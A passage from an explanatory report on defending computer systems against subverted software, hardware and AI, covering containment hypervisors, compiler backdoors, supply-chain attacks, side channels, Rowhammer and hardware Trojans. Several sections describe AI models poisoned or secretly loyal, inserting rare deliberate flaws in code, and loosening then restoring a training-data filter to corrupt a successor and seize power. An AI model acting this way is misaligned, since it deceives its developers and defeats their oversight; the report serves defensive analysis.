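| Probation | The hypervisor restricts the ports or records more of what passes through them |
| Severed | The model can't use any port, but investigators can examine its memory |
| Offline | All cores lose power, and switches disconnect the cables |
| Decapitation | The machinery damages the cables, so people have to replace them |
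| Immolation | Fire, flooding or other means destroy the computers |

Seven administrators control the level. Any three can tighten it, but loosening it takes five. An AI would therefore have to persuade five administrators to gain more freedom. It would also need five to prevent the controls from being tightened, because if it persuaded only four, the other three could still act. The rule favours containment over availability, since anyone who persuades three administrators can shut the system down.

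The 2025 paper describes a design but reports no prototype. Several parts of the design already exist separately. seL4 shows that engineers can verify a small hypervisor, and Apple's processors lock the kernel's code in a similar way. Separating the cores requires no new discovery, but a chip maker would have to build a special processor.

Even a perfect Guillotine machine would let through whatever its rules allow. A model could use a permitted port to send an engineer persuasive but harmful advice, or a program with a hidden flaw. Mickens and colleagues rely on a detector to recognise such behaviour. They include the detector in the trusted computing base, but treat it as a "black box" and only sketch how it might work.

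## Code and tools written by others, including by AI

Isolation limits what a program can reach, but owners still have to give some programs access to what they are protecting. Other people wrote nearly all of those programs and the compilers that built them. Anderson's panel worried about compilers in 1972. Two years later, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, evaluating the Multics operating system for the US Air Force, described a compiler backdoor that would survive rebuilding the compiler. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, later built one.

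### Thompson's compiler

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), a Turing Award lecture, explained the attack. It relies on the fact that programmers usually write C compilers in C, so they need an existing C compiler to build a new one.

He began with a harmless example. C programmers write certain special characters as a backslash and a letter. Suppose a compiler's developers want "\v" to mean the vertical tab, character number 11. They put the number 11 in the compiler's source code and build it. The new compiler now understands "\v", so they can replace the 11 in the source with "\v" and build again. The number no longer appears in the source, but each new compiler binary gets it from the binary that compiled it.

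Thompson used the same trick for a backdoor:

1. He added code to the compiler that recognised the Unix login program. Whenever the compiler built that program, it made it accept a second password that only Thompson knew.
2. He added more code that recognised the compiler itself and inserted both additions into it.
3. He built this compiler and installed it as the official one.
4. He deleted both additions from the source.

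Anyone who rebuilt the compiler from the clean source now got a subverted compiler, which put the backdoor into every new copy of the login program. Wheeler (2010) reports in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that Thompson used the attack successfully on another group at Bell Labs, who never detected it. A set of personal notes, *Trusting Trust*, gives a conflicting account in which a colleague supposedly noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself.

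The demonstration proves that reading a program's source reveals what the computer will do only if every tool between the two does what it is supposed to, and that reading the source of those tools isn't enough to confirm that they do. Thompson drew a stronger moral, that you can't trust code you did not totally create yourself, which would rule out nearly all computing. But the backdoor was still there in the compiler's binary, and engineers can check a binary without reading it.

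### Checking one compiler with another

Wheeler (2009) worked out such a check in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* and proved that it works under stated assumptions. Henry Spencer had suggested the idea in a short 1998 posting.

Call the suspect binary A and its source code s. Let T be a second compiler with a different origin, and write c(s, X) for the binary that compiler X produces from s. For a compiler that builds itself, the check goes like this:

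1. Build s with A. The result should be identical to A. If it isn't, the engineers probably have the wrong source or settings. (A subverted compiler can pass this step.)
2. Build s with T to get B₁ = c(s, T).
3. Build s again with that result to get B₂ = c(s, B₁).
4. Compare B₂ with A, bit for bit.

B₁ and A will be very different files because T generates different machine instructions, but if both are faithful to s, they do the same thing. In Wheeler's example, two C compilers turn a program that prints 2 + 2 into different binaries, and both binaries print 4. Here the program is a compiler and its output is another binary, so B₂ should match A exactly. If A contains Thompson's additions, B₁ won't, because T doesn't insert them. B₂ will then also be clean and won't match A.

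The check rests on several assumptions:

- T, the computer and the comparison program contain nothing that affects these particular builds. T may be slow, and may even have backdoors that other programs would trigger.
- T interprets s as its authors intended, including any non-standard features of the language.
- The compiler that s describes always produces the same output from the same input.
- The engineers have the real source and the real binary.

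A mismatch shows that one of these failed or that A doesn't correspond to s, which may be accidental. Wheeler tried the check on four compilers, including the large GCC compiler and a small one that had been deliberately corrupted. Always using T would have two drawbacks: T may lack features that people need, and an attacker would only have to subvert T. With the check, the attacker has to subvert both compilers, and the owner can repeat it with a third.

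A match doesn't show that s is free of malicious code. Somebody still has to read s, which is much easier than reading machine instructions.

### Reproducible builds and tiny seeds

Until fairly recently, two people who built the same source usually got different files, because the build recorded the time, the folder name or the order in which the disk listed files. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone can rebuild a program and compare hashes.

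Comparing independent builds of the same source catches an attacker who leaves the source alone and tampers with the build. In 2020, SolarWinds, an American software company, discovered that intruders had planted code that inserted a backdoor into its product during the build. The company had signed the result and sent it to as many as 18,000 customers. A clean computer would have produced a different file from the same source, which would have revealed the tampering if anyone had been in a position to compare the two.

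Reproducible builds are now routine for a few security-critical projects, such as Tor Browser and Bitcoin Core. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, can reproduce well over 90% of its packages in its own tests. Buyers of commercial software usually can't check it this way because they don't have the source code.

But if everyone who rebuilds a program uses the same subverted compiler, they all get the same subverted binary. Bootstrapping avoids this by starting from a program small enough for a person to check by hand. Since 2023, Guix, another version of Linux, has been able to build its packages from a 357-byte seed. The seed only turns typed pairs of digits into machine instructions. Engineers use it to build a slightly better tool, then a simple assembler, a basic C compiler, an old version of GCC and finally a modern one.

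Few other systems bootstrap from as little precompiled code as Guix. Even in Guix, the process runs on an existing kernel and a processor that nobody has bootstrapped, and it is controlled by a ready-made program much larger than that initial code. Somebody also has to read all the source code used in the process, or trust it.

### What random testing found in CompCert

A compiler with no malicious code can still mistranslate a program because of a bug. CompCert, a C compiler developed by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, comes with a machine-checked proof that the code it generates behaves as the C program specifies.

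Researchers at the University of Utah tested compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, builds each one with several compilers and compares the results. By 2011 it had found more than 325 previously unknown bugs in compilers, including GCC and LLVM. It also found some in CompCert, but in parts that its correctness proof didn't cover, such as the code that first reads the program. In the version of CompCert then under development, about six years of processor time turned up no mistranslations. The optimising stages, where other compilers had many errors, seemed to have none.

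CompCert's proof doesn't defeat Thompson's attack by itself, because it covers only CompCert's source, which an ordinary compiler turns into a binary. The CakeML project, which built a verified compiler for another language, closed this gap by running the compiler on itself inside the proof system, so the theorem covers the compiler's own machine instructions.

### A faithful build of subverted source

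None of these methods would have stopped the attack on xz, a small compression program that comes with most Linux systems. Somebody using the name Jia Tan started contributing useful changes in 2021, when only one volunteer maintained the project. Other accounts pressed the volunteer to accept more help, and Jia Tan became a maintainer who could publish new versions.

In February 2024, Jia Tan published a version of xz that contained a backdoor. The malicious code was hidden in compressed test files that looked like deliberately damaged samples, and a build script unpacked it. On some Linux systems, the service that handles remote logins loads xz's code, and there the backdoor let the holder of a secret key run any command. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor in March because logins were taking about half a second too long. By then it had reached test versions of several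 Linux systems but hardly any stable ones.

A reproducible build would not have exposed the backdoor, because every rebuild from the release would have contained it. Wheeler's check would have found no problem either, because the compiler was not compromised. Comparing the published release with the project's public repository might have helped, because the crucial part of the build script was only in the release. But releases often contain generated scripts that aren't in the repository, so an extra one would not have looked odd.

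A build can also use code from the wrong source. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes how, in 2022, an attacker uploaded a malicious package called "torchtriton" to the main public library of Python software. PyTorch, a popular tool for building AI models, needed a package of the same name from a different library, but the standard installer gave the public library priority. The malicious package copied usernames and private files from the machines that installed it.

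### AI as the author

Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged (accepted into its shared code base) in May. Even if the company's figure is somewhat too high, Claude is in roughly the position that Jia Tan had in xz, as a prolific contributor whom everybody else depends on.

Most flaws in AI-written code are presumably accidental. These flaws, such as missing length checks, occur wherever the programming is difficult, no matter who would benefit, so engineers can estimate how many there are by examining a sample of the code. A sample is much less informative about a model that inserts flaws deliberately, because the model may write a thousand clean programs and put one flaw in the login service. Counting flaws doesn't help much either, because if a company's code normally gains 100 exploitable flaws a month, give or take 10, nobody would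 notice five deliberate ones.

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) use the title term to mean keeping AI systems free of secret or unauthorised changes. They imagine a foreign intelligence service that poisons the training data of a popular coding agent. The agent then adds subtle bugs only when it sees signs that it is working on American code, and rarely enough that the bugs look normal. When researchers find out nine months later, nobody can tell which of the code written in the meantime is safe.

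The story is fiction, but some of its elements are real. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They estimate that the documents contained about 287,000 tokens (word fragments). If a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker has to supply a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens. In a training set of 100 trillion tokens, that is only about 0.0003%. The calculation assumes that a far larger model would be just as easy to poison, which the research didn't test.

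A backdoor of this kind has a fixed trigger. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, is about models that secretly advance the interests of a particular person, company or state. According to the paper, researchers can already train simple versions into open-weight models, and tests that only look at a model's answers miss them. A paper described in Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* classifies such models by how broad a range of situations triggers them and how freely they choose what to do. Thompson's compiler would be at the narrow end of both scales, with two fixed triggers and two fixed actions. A model at the other end would decide for itself when and how to help whoever it secretly serves.

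### An AI that builds its successor

Suppose a secretly loyal model maintains the program that filters training data for the next model. It loosens the filter so that a few hundred documents teaching the same loyalty get through, then restores it once the new model has trained on them. The code is clean again, as Thompson's was after he deleted his additions, and the new model takes over maintaining it. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes scenarios in which models tamper with training like this and eventually seize power for their hidden master. A model with no human master might do the same for goals it acquired by accident. Banerjee and Aarne doubted that the models of the time could tamper with a successor, but expected that later ones might.

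The defences against Thompson's attack don't carry over well:

| | Compiler | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| What people can inspect | Source code | Training code, plus far more data than anyone could read |
| What the computer runs | Machine instructions | Billions of learned numbers |
| Does a rebuild give an identical file? | Yes, with a reproducible build | Usually not, because training involves chance |
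| Can an independent tool check it? | Yes, a second compiler can | Only partly: a second model can check the data, but training on its data gives a different model |

Wheeler points out that a compiler attack is fragile. If programmers change the compiler enough, the trigger may no longer match its code, and the backdoor then won't be copied into new versions. A capable AI could recognise the rewritten code and adapt the attack, so this weakness may disappear.

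Diversity still helps. A model can pass on a trait to another model through seemingly unrelated data, but according to Banerjee and Aarne this works only if both come from the same base model. Using data from another developer's model should therefore prevent it. They also recommend that several people approve any change to a filter, and that engineers plant known bad documents to check whether the filter still catches them. In the example above, such a test would have exposed the loosened filter if somebody had run it before the old model restored the original. Hashes can confirm that a finished model hasn't changed since its developers approved it, but they are little use during training, when the weights change constantly.

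### Human review

People can read what an AI writes before they accept it, but there is a lot of it. If an engineer can read 300 lines an hour with care, and AI agents write 30,000 lines a day, a company needs 100 hours of careful reading every day. (The figures are invented, but the agents' output can grow much faster than the number of engineers.)

Deliberate flaws are also hard to see. The Underhanded C Contest asked programmers to write clear, innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaved, with extra credit if the flaw would pass for an honest mistake. In 2015 the task was to write a program to help nuclear inspectors confirm that a warhead was real. In the winning entry, two files used the same name for two different number formats, which made it possible to fool the program's check.

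Review is therefore most useful for small amounts of critical code, such as build scripts, data filters and lists of who may access what. Leaving that review to one overworked volunteer would still be a mistake.

### Several independent models

Owners could ask several models to write the same program and compare the results. Engineers call this N-version programming and have used it for decades in a few critical systems. The Airbus A310 had two separately written programs to control its wing flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed. In a Swedish railway system, a mismatch turned the signals red. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that cost was the main obstacle and that language models have sharply reduced it.

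The case for this method assumes that separate programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a small missile-defence program from one specification, and the researchers ran each version on the same million random inputs. Of the 27 versions, 23 succeeded more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent, and eight versions failed together on two of those inputs.

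About half of the faults involved more than one program. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the second and third points may be in the same direction from the first or in opposite directions, and more than one student forgot the same case. Some parts of the problem were apparently harder than others. Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from a single small problem, and that the method could still be useful, though it was less reliable than the theory predicted.

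Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for systems that must almost never fail, no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. At a rate of one failure per billion hours, a test on one machine would take more than 100,000 years, on average, to produce a single failure.

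AI models may well share more mistakes than those students did, because they learn from much of the same text. If two models each miss 10% of planted flaws, 1% get past both when their misses are independent, but 10% do when they miss the same flaws. An attacker who poisons a public code repository may also affect several developers' models at once.

Using several models is more promising when only one of them has been deliberately subverted. Wheeler argued that Knight and Leveson's result doesn't undermine his compiler check, because two compilers are extremely unlikely to contain the same self-copying backdoor by accident. His check also requires them to agree on only one input, the compiler's source. Similarly, if three models from different developers each write a valve controller and only one controller contains a backdoor, the other two will outvote it when the backdoor is triggered,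 even if testing missed the backdoor. The owner must run all three versions permanently, on separate machines, and trust the program that counts the votes. Banerjee and Aarne suggest a cheaper version for governments, which would buy AI systems from several developers and use them to check one another's work.

### Accepting only code with a proof

The check on proof-carrying code rejects code with a flaw that breaks the specification, whether the flaw is deliberate or accidental. Reviewers therefore don't have to work out whether the author was careless, disloyal or a subverted AI.

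The specification becomes the obvious place to attack. A disloyal model that writes both the program and the specification could leave the pump's pressure limit out of the specification. People therefore have to write the specification, or at least read it closely, but most of the software that AI now writes has no specification.

Thompson's problem also applies to the proof checker, because some compiler has to build it. A subverted checker could accept false proofs even if its source code looked perfect. But checkers are small, so owners could run several, written by different people and built with unrelated compilers on different kinds of machine. An attacker would then have to get a false proof past all of them.

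## Leaks, faults and altered chips beneath verified software

A proof checker and the programs whose proofs it accepts all run on processors. A proof about a program, like the claim about the signing server, assumes that the processor works as its manual describes. Arm and RISC-V processors now have mathematical specifications, and the check on seL4's binaries uses them. But Heiser points out in *seL4* that nothing guarantees that an actual processor follows its specification.

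The hardware can fail its owner in three ways. A processor can behave exactly as its manual specifies and still leak secrets through timing, which the manual doesn't cover. Memory can change when no program has written to it. Someone may also have altered the chip before it reached the owner.

### Secrets in the timing

A side channel is an unintended leak of information through timing, power use, heat, radiation or shared hardware. Suppose a program checks an eight-letter password one letter at a time and stops at the first wrong letter. It takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first letter is right. An attacker who times the replies can find each letter in turn in at most 26 tries, so the whole password takes at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses, instead of up to 26^8, or about 209 billion. In practice, the attacker has to repeat each guess many times to average out random delays. The program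 still meets its specification, which covers only which passwords it accepts.

An attacker who runs a program on the same processor may not need any replies. Processors keep copies of recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. Reading from the cache takes a few nanoseconds, while reading from main memory takes perhaps 100. The cache is small, so new data pushes out old data, and different programs often share it. Suppose a victim's program looks up an entry in a table, and its secret key determines which one:

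1. The attacker fills the cache with their own data.
2. The victim's program runs. The entry it looks up pushes out one piece of the attacker's data.
3. The attacker reads their own data again and times each read. The slow one shows roughly which entry the victim used, and therefore some bits of the key.

The attacker never touches the victim's memory, so the kernel's memory protection doesn't stop this, even if somebody has proved it correct.

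A leak of one bit per second can reveal a 256-bit key in a little over four minutes. At the same rate, leaking the weights of a large AI model, which might fill a terabyte (8 × 10^12 bits), would take about 250,000 years. Slowing leaks can therefore protect a model's weights but not a long-lived key.

### Spectre

In January 2018, Paul Kocher, Jann Horn and other researchers published Spectre, an attack that affected processors from Intel, AMD and Arm. It exploits the way fast processors avoid waiting for a program's checks to finish. The processor predicts the result of a check from past checks and runs ahead. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the work, but the data it loaded stays in the cache.

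Suppose a program holds a list of 16 entries and always checks that a requested position is on the list before reading it:

1. The attacker requests valid positions many times, so the processor comes to predict that the check will pass.
2. The attacker requests position 5,000, where another part of the program keeps a secret byte. The processor runs ahead of the check and reads the byte, which is 83.
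3. The program's next instruction uses that value to pick an entry from a second table, so entry 83 goes into the cache.
4. The check fails, and the processor discards both reads.
5. The attacker times a read of each of the table's 256 entries. Entry 83 is fast, so the secret byte is 83.

This program has the length check that the program with the 16-byte name lacked. A proof that it never reads outside its list would be correct according to the processor's manual, but the manual covers the values a program ends up with and not what remains in the cache. The processors had met their published specifications.

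Programmers can add instructions that stop the processor from running ahead at risky points, and kernels can clear the processor's record of past checks. These measures slow programs down, and researchers keep finding variants of the attacks that get around them. In 2025, a team at ETH Zurich described VMScape, an attack in which a virtual machine on an AMD processor read the memory of the software that managed it at about 32 bytes per second, fast enough to read a 256-bit key in one second.

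### Preventing timing leaks

Programmers who write cryptographic software try to make it constant-time, which means that a secret never affects which instructions run, which addresses they use or how long they take. A constant-time password check compares all eight letters even if the first is wrong. If a program has to choose between a and b according to a secret bit s, it calculates

s × a + (1 − s) × b,

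which gives a when s is 1 and b when s is 0, with the same steps in both cases.

This works only if neither the compiler nor the processor undermines it. To speed up the program, a compiler may turn the formula back into a choice between two routes. In 2024, the GoFetch attack extracted keys from constant-time code on Apple's M-series processors. These chips save time by loading data that a program seems likely to need, and they sometimes treated values derived from the key as memory addresses. It's also unrealistic to rewrite all the code that handles secrets as constant-time code.

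The kernel can instead try to keep programs from affecting one another's timing. Qian Ge, Heiser and colleagues proposed this for seL4 in 2019 and called it time protection. The kernel gives each group of programs its own part of the larger caches and its own copy of the kernel. Before another group uses the same core, the kernel clears the small caches and the record of past checks. Clearing takes longer when there is more to clear, which would reveal something about the programs that just ran, so the kernel waits until a fixed moment before starting the next program.

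Ge and colleagues found that some commercial processors had no way to clear all the internal state that can leak information between programs. Nils Wistoff and colleagues later added an instruction for this to an open RISC-V processor and could no longer measure the leaks it targeted. Time protection also doesn't prevent leaks between programs on different cores that compete for the same connection to memory. In March 2026, Heiser described seL4's work on timing leaks as still in progress.

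Proofs about timing depend on hardware details that manufacturers may not publish. Heiser reports that seL4's verified limits on how long its operations take became outdated after Arm stopped publishing instruction timings. His team has recently redone the analysis for open RISC-V processors.

### Bits that change by themselves

Main memory stores each bit as electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks away, so the memory chip renews it in every row of cells, typically every 64 milliseconds. To read one cell, the chip has to activate the whole row, which slightly disturbs the neighbouring rows. Rowhammer attacks activate a row so often between two renewals that a cell in a neighbouring row loses its charge and its bit flips.

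An activation takes about 50 nanoseconds, so about 1.3 million fit into the 64 milliseconds between renewals. In 2014, Yoongu Kim and colleagues flipped a bit with as few as 139,000 activations. By 2020, about 4,800 were enough on some chips, because manufacturers had made the cells smaller and packed them closer together.

Google researchers used such flips to take over a Linux machine in 2015. Their program made the kernel fill much of the memory with the tables that control which physical memory each program can reach, then hammered until a flipped bit gave it access to one of these tables. It could then edit that table to reach all of the machine's memory.

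Software proofs don't rule this out because they assume that memory changes only when something writes to it. The seL4 proof covers every step the code takes, but if a bit flips between steps, the system can stop matching its specification even though the code is correct. Heiser writes that if somebody can make hardware misbehave in this way, "all bets are off". In the pump controller, the pressure limit of 60 is 00111100 in binary, and flipping the first bit raises it to 188.

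Flipping a few bits can also ruin an AI model. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack that flipped 13 of the 93 million bits in an image-recognition model and cut its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%. It also cites work in which fewer than ten flips ruined a language model with about a billion parameters. An attacker can sometimes cause such flips from another virtual machine on the same computer.

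The existing defences all have limits:

- Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each word. It usually corrects one flipped bit and detects two, but three or more can get through. Lucian Cojocar and colleagues demonstrated this on real machines in 2019.
- Many memory chips watch for busy rows and renew their neighbours early. They can track only a few rows, so attackers overwhelm them with complicated patterns. In 2021, researchers flipped bits in all 40 of the DDR4 memory modules they tested. In 2025, an attack called Phoenix worked on all 15 of the newer DDR5 modules its developers tested, which came from one manufacturer.
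- Since 2024, the DDR5 standard has included an option to count the activations of every row. This should be much harder to evade, but it doesn't protect memory that people have already installed.
- Owners can give programs that must not affect each other physically separate memory chips, which Guillotine's design does for its hypervisor. This costs more and prevents them from sharing spare memory.

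Graphics processors, which run most AI models, can have the same problem. In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto flipped bits in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000. Error correction stopped the flips they had found, but it slowed AI models by up to 10%.

Rahaman and colleagues propose adding counters to AI chips to detect unusual activity inside a model. In their tests on language models, the detector was 74% to 95% accurate, and repairs only partly restored the models. The detector could be a useful alarm, but an attacker who can try repeatedly would probably get past it.

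### Chips altered before delivery

Most companies that design chips send the design file to an outside manufacturer, and someone could alter it on the way or inside the factory. A malicious change made during design or manufacture is called a hardware Trojan. It can be very small, and the chip's owner can't patch it.

A transistor's behaviour depends on dopants, impurities that the factory adds to the silicon. Georg Becker and colleagues showed in 2013 that an attacker could fix the outputs of a few transistors at 0 or 1 by changing only their dopants, leaving every wire and shape on the chip the same. They applied this to a design based on Intel's random number generator, which should produce numbers with 128 unpredictable bits. An attacker could reduce this to 32, for example, which leaves only 2^32, or about 4 billion, possibilities. The numbers would still pass statistical tests for randomness.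 If the signing server used one as its secret number k, the attacker could try every possible value and calculate the private key.

The generator also had a built-in self-test, which compressed the circuit's outputs into a short signature and compared it with the correct one. Becker's team chose changes that gave the correct signature. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) explains that this is possible because different circuits can produce the same signature. According to the same paper, measuring a chip's power use or timing typically detects only Trojans at least a thousandth to a ten-thousandth the size of the original design. On a chip with 20 billion transistors, that means at least 2 million transistors.

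In 2016, Kaiyuan Yang, Matthew Hicks and colleagues at the University of Michigan built a processor with a Trojan called A2, which could be as small as a single logic gate. It stores a little charge whenever a nearby wire switches, but the charge soon leaks away, so it never builds up in ordinary use. If a program makes the wire switch rapidly enough, the charge builds up until the Trojan changes the bit that records whether the processor is in unrestricted mode. Any program that does this can therefore take over the machine, even if the kernel works correctly. Because the trigger is analogue, tools that check the chip's digital logic can miss it.

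### Comparing a chip with its design

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes how a team led by Endres Puschner and Steffen Becker tested whether people could find altered chips by comparing electron microscope images with the design files. The team photographed four chips, one from each of the manufacturing generations known as 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. The researchers couldn't alter finished chips, so one of them changed the design files afterwards, and the others searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were.

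The method found 37 of the 40 changes and missed three, all on the 28-nanometre chip. It also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that designers combine into a chip. An expert could examine 500 cells by hand.

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, tried a new method on the same images, which compares the positions of vias, tiny vertical connections that show up as bright dots. Their results cover the 24 changes that replaced one standard cell with another:

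| Chip | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | Over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

However, a knowledgeable attacker would choose cells that look alike. On the 28-nanometre chip, Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs of cells that had different functions but the same pattern of vias. Most paired an inverter, which turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, with a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged. The team then swapped two such cells in a design for Ibex, an open RISC-V processor. The change made the circuit that decides whether a program may use protected resources approve every request. The team never manufactured this version, and its owner would notice once an ordinary program got access it shouldn't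 have. A Trojan that waited for a trigger would need more changes.

Sharper images wouldn't solve the problem if the two cells have the same pattern, but designers can avoid it by leaving such cells out. When Dorschel and colleagues excluded the nine cell types in those pairs from the design, the chip's area grew by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would look different from the cell it replaced.

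The remedy assumes that the attacker can only swap standard cells. Some electron-microscope techniques can also reveal changes to dopants, but Dorschel and colleagues expect them to be costly and difficult to apply to a whole chip. If a factory is malicious and can do anything, they see no practical defence.

### Inspection without destroying the chip

Engineers have to strip a chip to photograph its transistors with an electron microscope. This destroys the chip, so the owner has to use one that hasn't been inspected this way. Andrew Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, describes a cheap way to look at the chip that the owner will use. Silicon becomes transparent to infrared light at wavelengths of about 1,000 to 1,100 nanometres. Huang removed the infrared filter from an ordinary digital camera, lit the back of a chip with infrared lamps and photographed the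 circuits through the silicon. The chip can stay in the finished product if its packaging leaves the back exposed.

| Method | Finest detail | Effect on the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared camera (IRIS) | About 1.1 micrometres per pixel, which shows blocks of memory but not single gates | None |
| Electron microscope | A few nanometres, which shows single transistors | Destroys it |
| X-ray ptychography | About 4 nanometres | Can leave it intact, but needs an X-ray source the size of a building |

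The X-ray method is also slow. Fattaruso's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* reports that one recent image of a tiny part of a chip took 40 hours of data collection, although better equipment could in theory reduce this to an hour.

A logic gate on a 28-nanometre chip is about 0.8 micrometres tall, so IRIS would miss the two swapped cells in Ibex. Huang wants to combine IRIS with a self-test whose result depends on the chip's internal state during normal use. To fake the result, a Trojan would need extra circuitry for each bit of that state, and Huang roughly estimates that a few bits would make it large enough for the camera to detect at 28 nanometres. IRIS can already rule out larger additions. *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust*, a post on Huang's blog bunniestudios, explains that even a basic home setup can show whether a chip contains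 more memory blocks than its design specifies.

That comparison requires a public design, which most manufacturers don't provide. Huang helped create the Baochip-1x chip for this purpose. *Baochip-1x*, from bunniestudios, describes the chip as a "mostly-open" security chip that TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes on its 22-nanometre process.

### Chips in an AI data centre

AI processors are much harder to inspect. They have tens of billions of transistors, and most depend on a few companies, such as NVIDIA for design and TSMC for manufacture. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues write that nobody knows how to check a finished chip of this kind without destroying it, or how to prove that two chips are identical. They also expect the companies and their governments to resist outside inspection of the design and manufacture, because it would reveal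 trade secrets.

An owner could inspect a random sample of chips, destroying them in the process. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 processors and examines 100 of them with a method that never misses a Trojan. If 1,000 of the processors are altered, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If only one is altered, the chance is 0.1%. Sampling therefore helps only against an attacker who needs many altered chips.

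Because AI data centres rely on a few suppliers, one successful attack could affect most of them worldwide. Buying from a second designer may not help if both designers use the same factory. But having few suppliers also leaves fewer places to guard, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider the supply chain narrow enough to monitor.

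Owners can also give the critical decisions to simpler chips. Harack and colleagues expect chips that people can inspect to be slower, which would be a serious drawback for training AI models but hardly matters for a chip that opens a valve or checks a signature. If a small, inspected chip controls everything that enters and leaves the AI processors, and encrypts whatever has to stay secret, a Trojan in one of those processors has fewer ways to do harm. The Trojan could still corrupt the model's answers, so the AI processors would remain in the trusted computing base for any property that depends on correct answers.

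### What an AI could do from a distance

An AI could exploit timing leaks and Rowhammer without physical access, because both need only software. The easiest way is to run a program on the target's processor or in a neighbouring virtual machine. AI agents that write and run code already have this kind of access on the machines they work on. A model that only answers questions has far less control over which memory rows the hardware activates, so Rowhammer would probably be much harder for it. An AI could still exploit a timing leak over a network by timing the replies of a badly written program.

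Using an existing Trojan such as A2 also takes only software, but the attacker has to know the trigger. Planting a Trojan is harder. Dorschel and colleagues warn that an attacker could swap cells remotely by tampering with a design file in transit to the factory or breaking into the factory's file storage. They recommend protecting these files against tampering, which a digital signature can do. But an AI system that helped design the chip might add the Trojan before anyone signed the file, and the finished chip would then match its design. To change only the dopants, an AI would need control of the factory's computers or help from someone who works there.

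## Cryptography against an attacker that can do mathematics

A signature on a chip's design file protects the file only while nobody can forge signatures. Signed firmware updates and the rules inside a DNA synthesiser depend on this too. *Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) claims that cryptography can prevent forgery by any AI, because its guarantees hold "regardless of an adversary's intelligence level". The paper makes this conditional on the keys staying secret and the underlying mathematical assumptions being true. An attacker who is good enough at mathematics might discover that one of those assumptions is false.

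### The Governable AI design

Wang and colleagues want to put a simple, predictable program, the rule enforcement module, between an AI and the machine it controls. In their main example, an AI drives a car, but only a separate controller has a connection to the steering, motor and brakes:

1. Transport experts write the rules, such as a maximum steering angle for each speed. An official signs them on an offline computer, using a private key that never leaves a USB device.
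2. The module checks the signature and loads the rules.
3. The AI orders a turn of 40 degrees at a speed where the limit is 10.
4. The module changes the 40 to 10 and passes the command on. For other violations, the rules may tell it to do nothing.

The module runs on what the paper calls a secure platform. The platform checks the module's own signature before starting it and stops every other program from using the steering or brakes.

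The design assumes that the AI runs on a separate device, that it can attack only through software and networks, and that people can write rules that would keep the public safe if every command obeyed them. The last assumption is hard to meet. A limit on steering angles is easy to write, but a car can obey it and still hit someone.

Wang and colleagues also give a formal proof that every command the module passes on is acceptable. The proof assumes that two different files never have the same hash. Such pairs must exist, though, because a 256-bit hash has only 2^256 possible values and the number of possible files is unlimited. Engineers rely on nobody being able to find one, but the paper's adversary has "infinite intelligence" and presumably could. The proof also considers only signatures made with a private key, so it leaves out a forger who calculates a valid signature from the public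 key alone, which a mathematical breakthrough might allow.

In modest experiments, GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, planned routes across grids with blocked squares. Alone, it succeeded in 90% of runs on a 3 × 3 grid and 10% on a 7 × 7 grid. When the module rejected illegal moves and prompted the model again, the model always succeeded. The prototype also refused to load an altered module or rule file. However, it runs on Linux, and even a correctly signed copy of Linux can have a flaw that an AI could exploit by sending the controller a malformed command.

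### Grounds for trusting a cipher

Some cryptography holds even against unlimited intelligence, because the attacker never sees enough information to work out the secret. This is called information-theoretic security, and the classic example is the one-time pad. To send the digit 7, the sender adds a secret random digit, say 5, and drops the tens, so 12 becomes 2. The receiver subtracts the 5 and adds back the dropped 10. An eavesdropper who sees the 2 learns nothing about the message, because every digit from 0 to 9 fits it with exactly one key, and all ten keys are equally likely.

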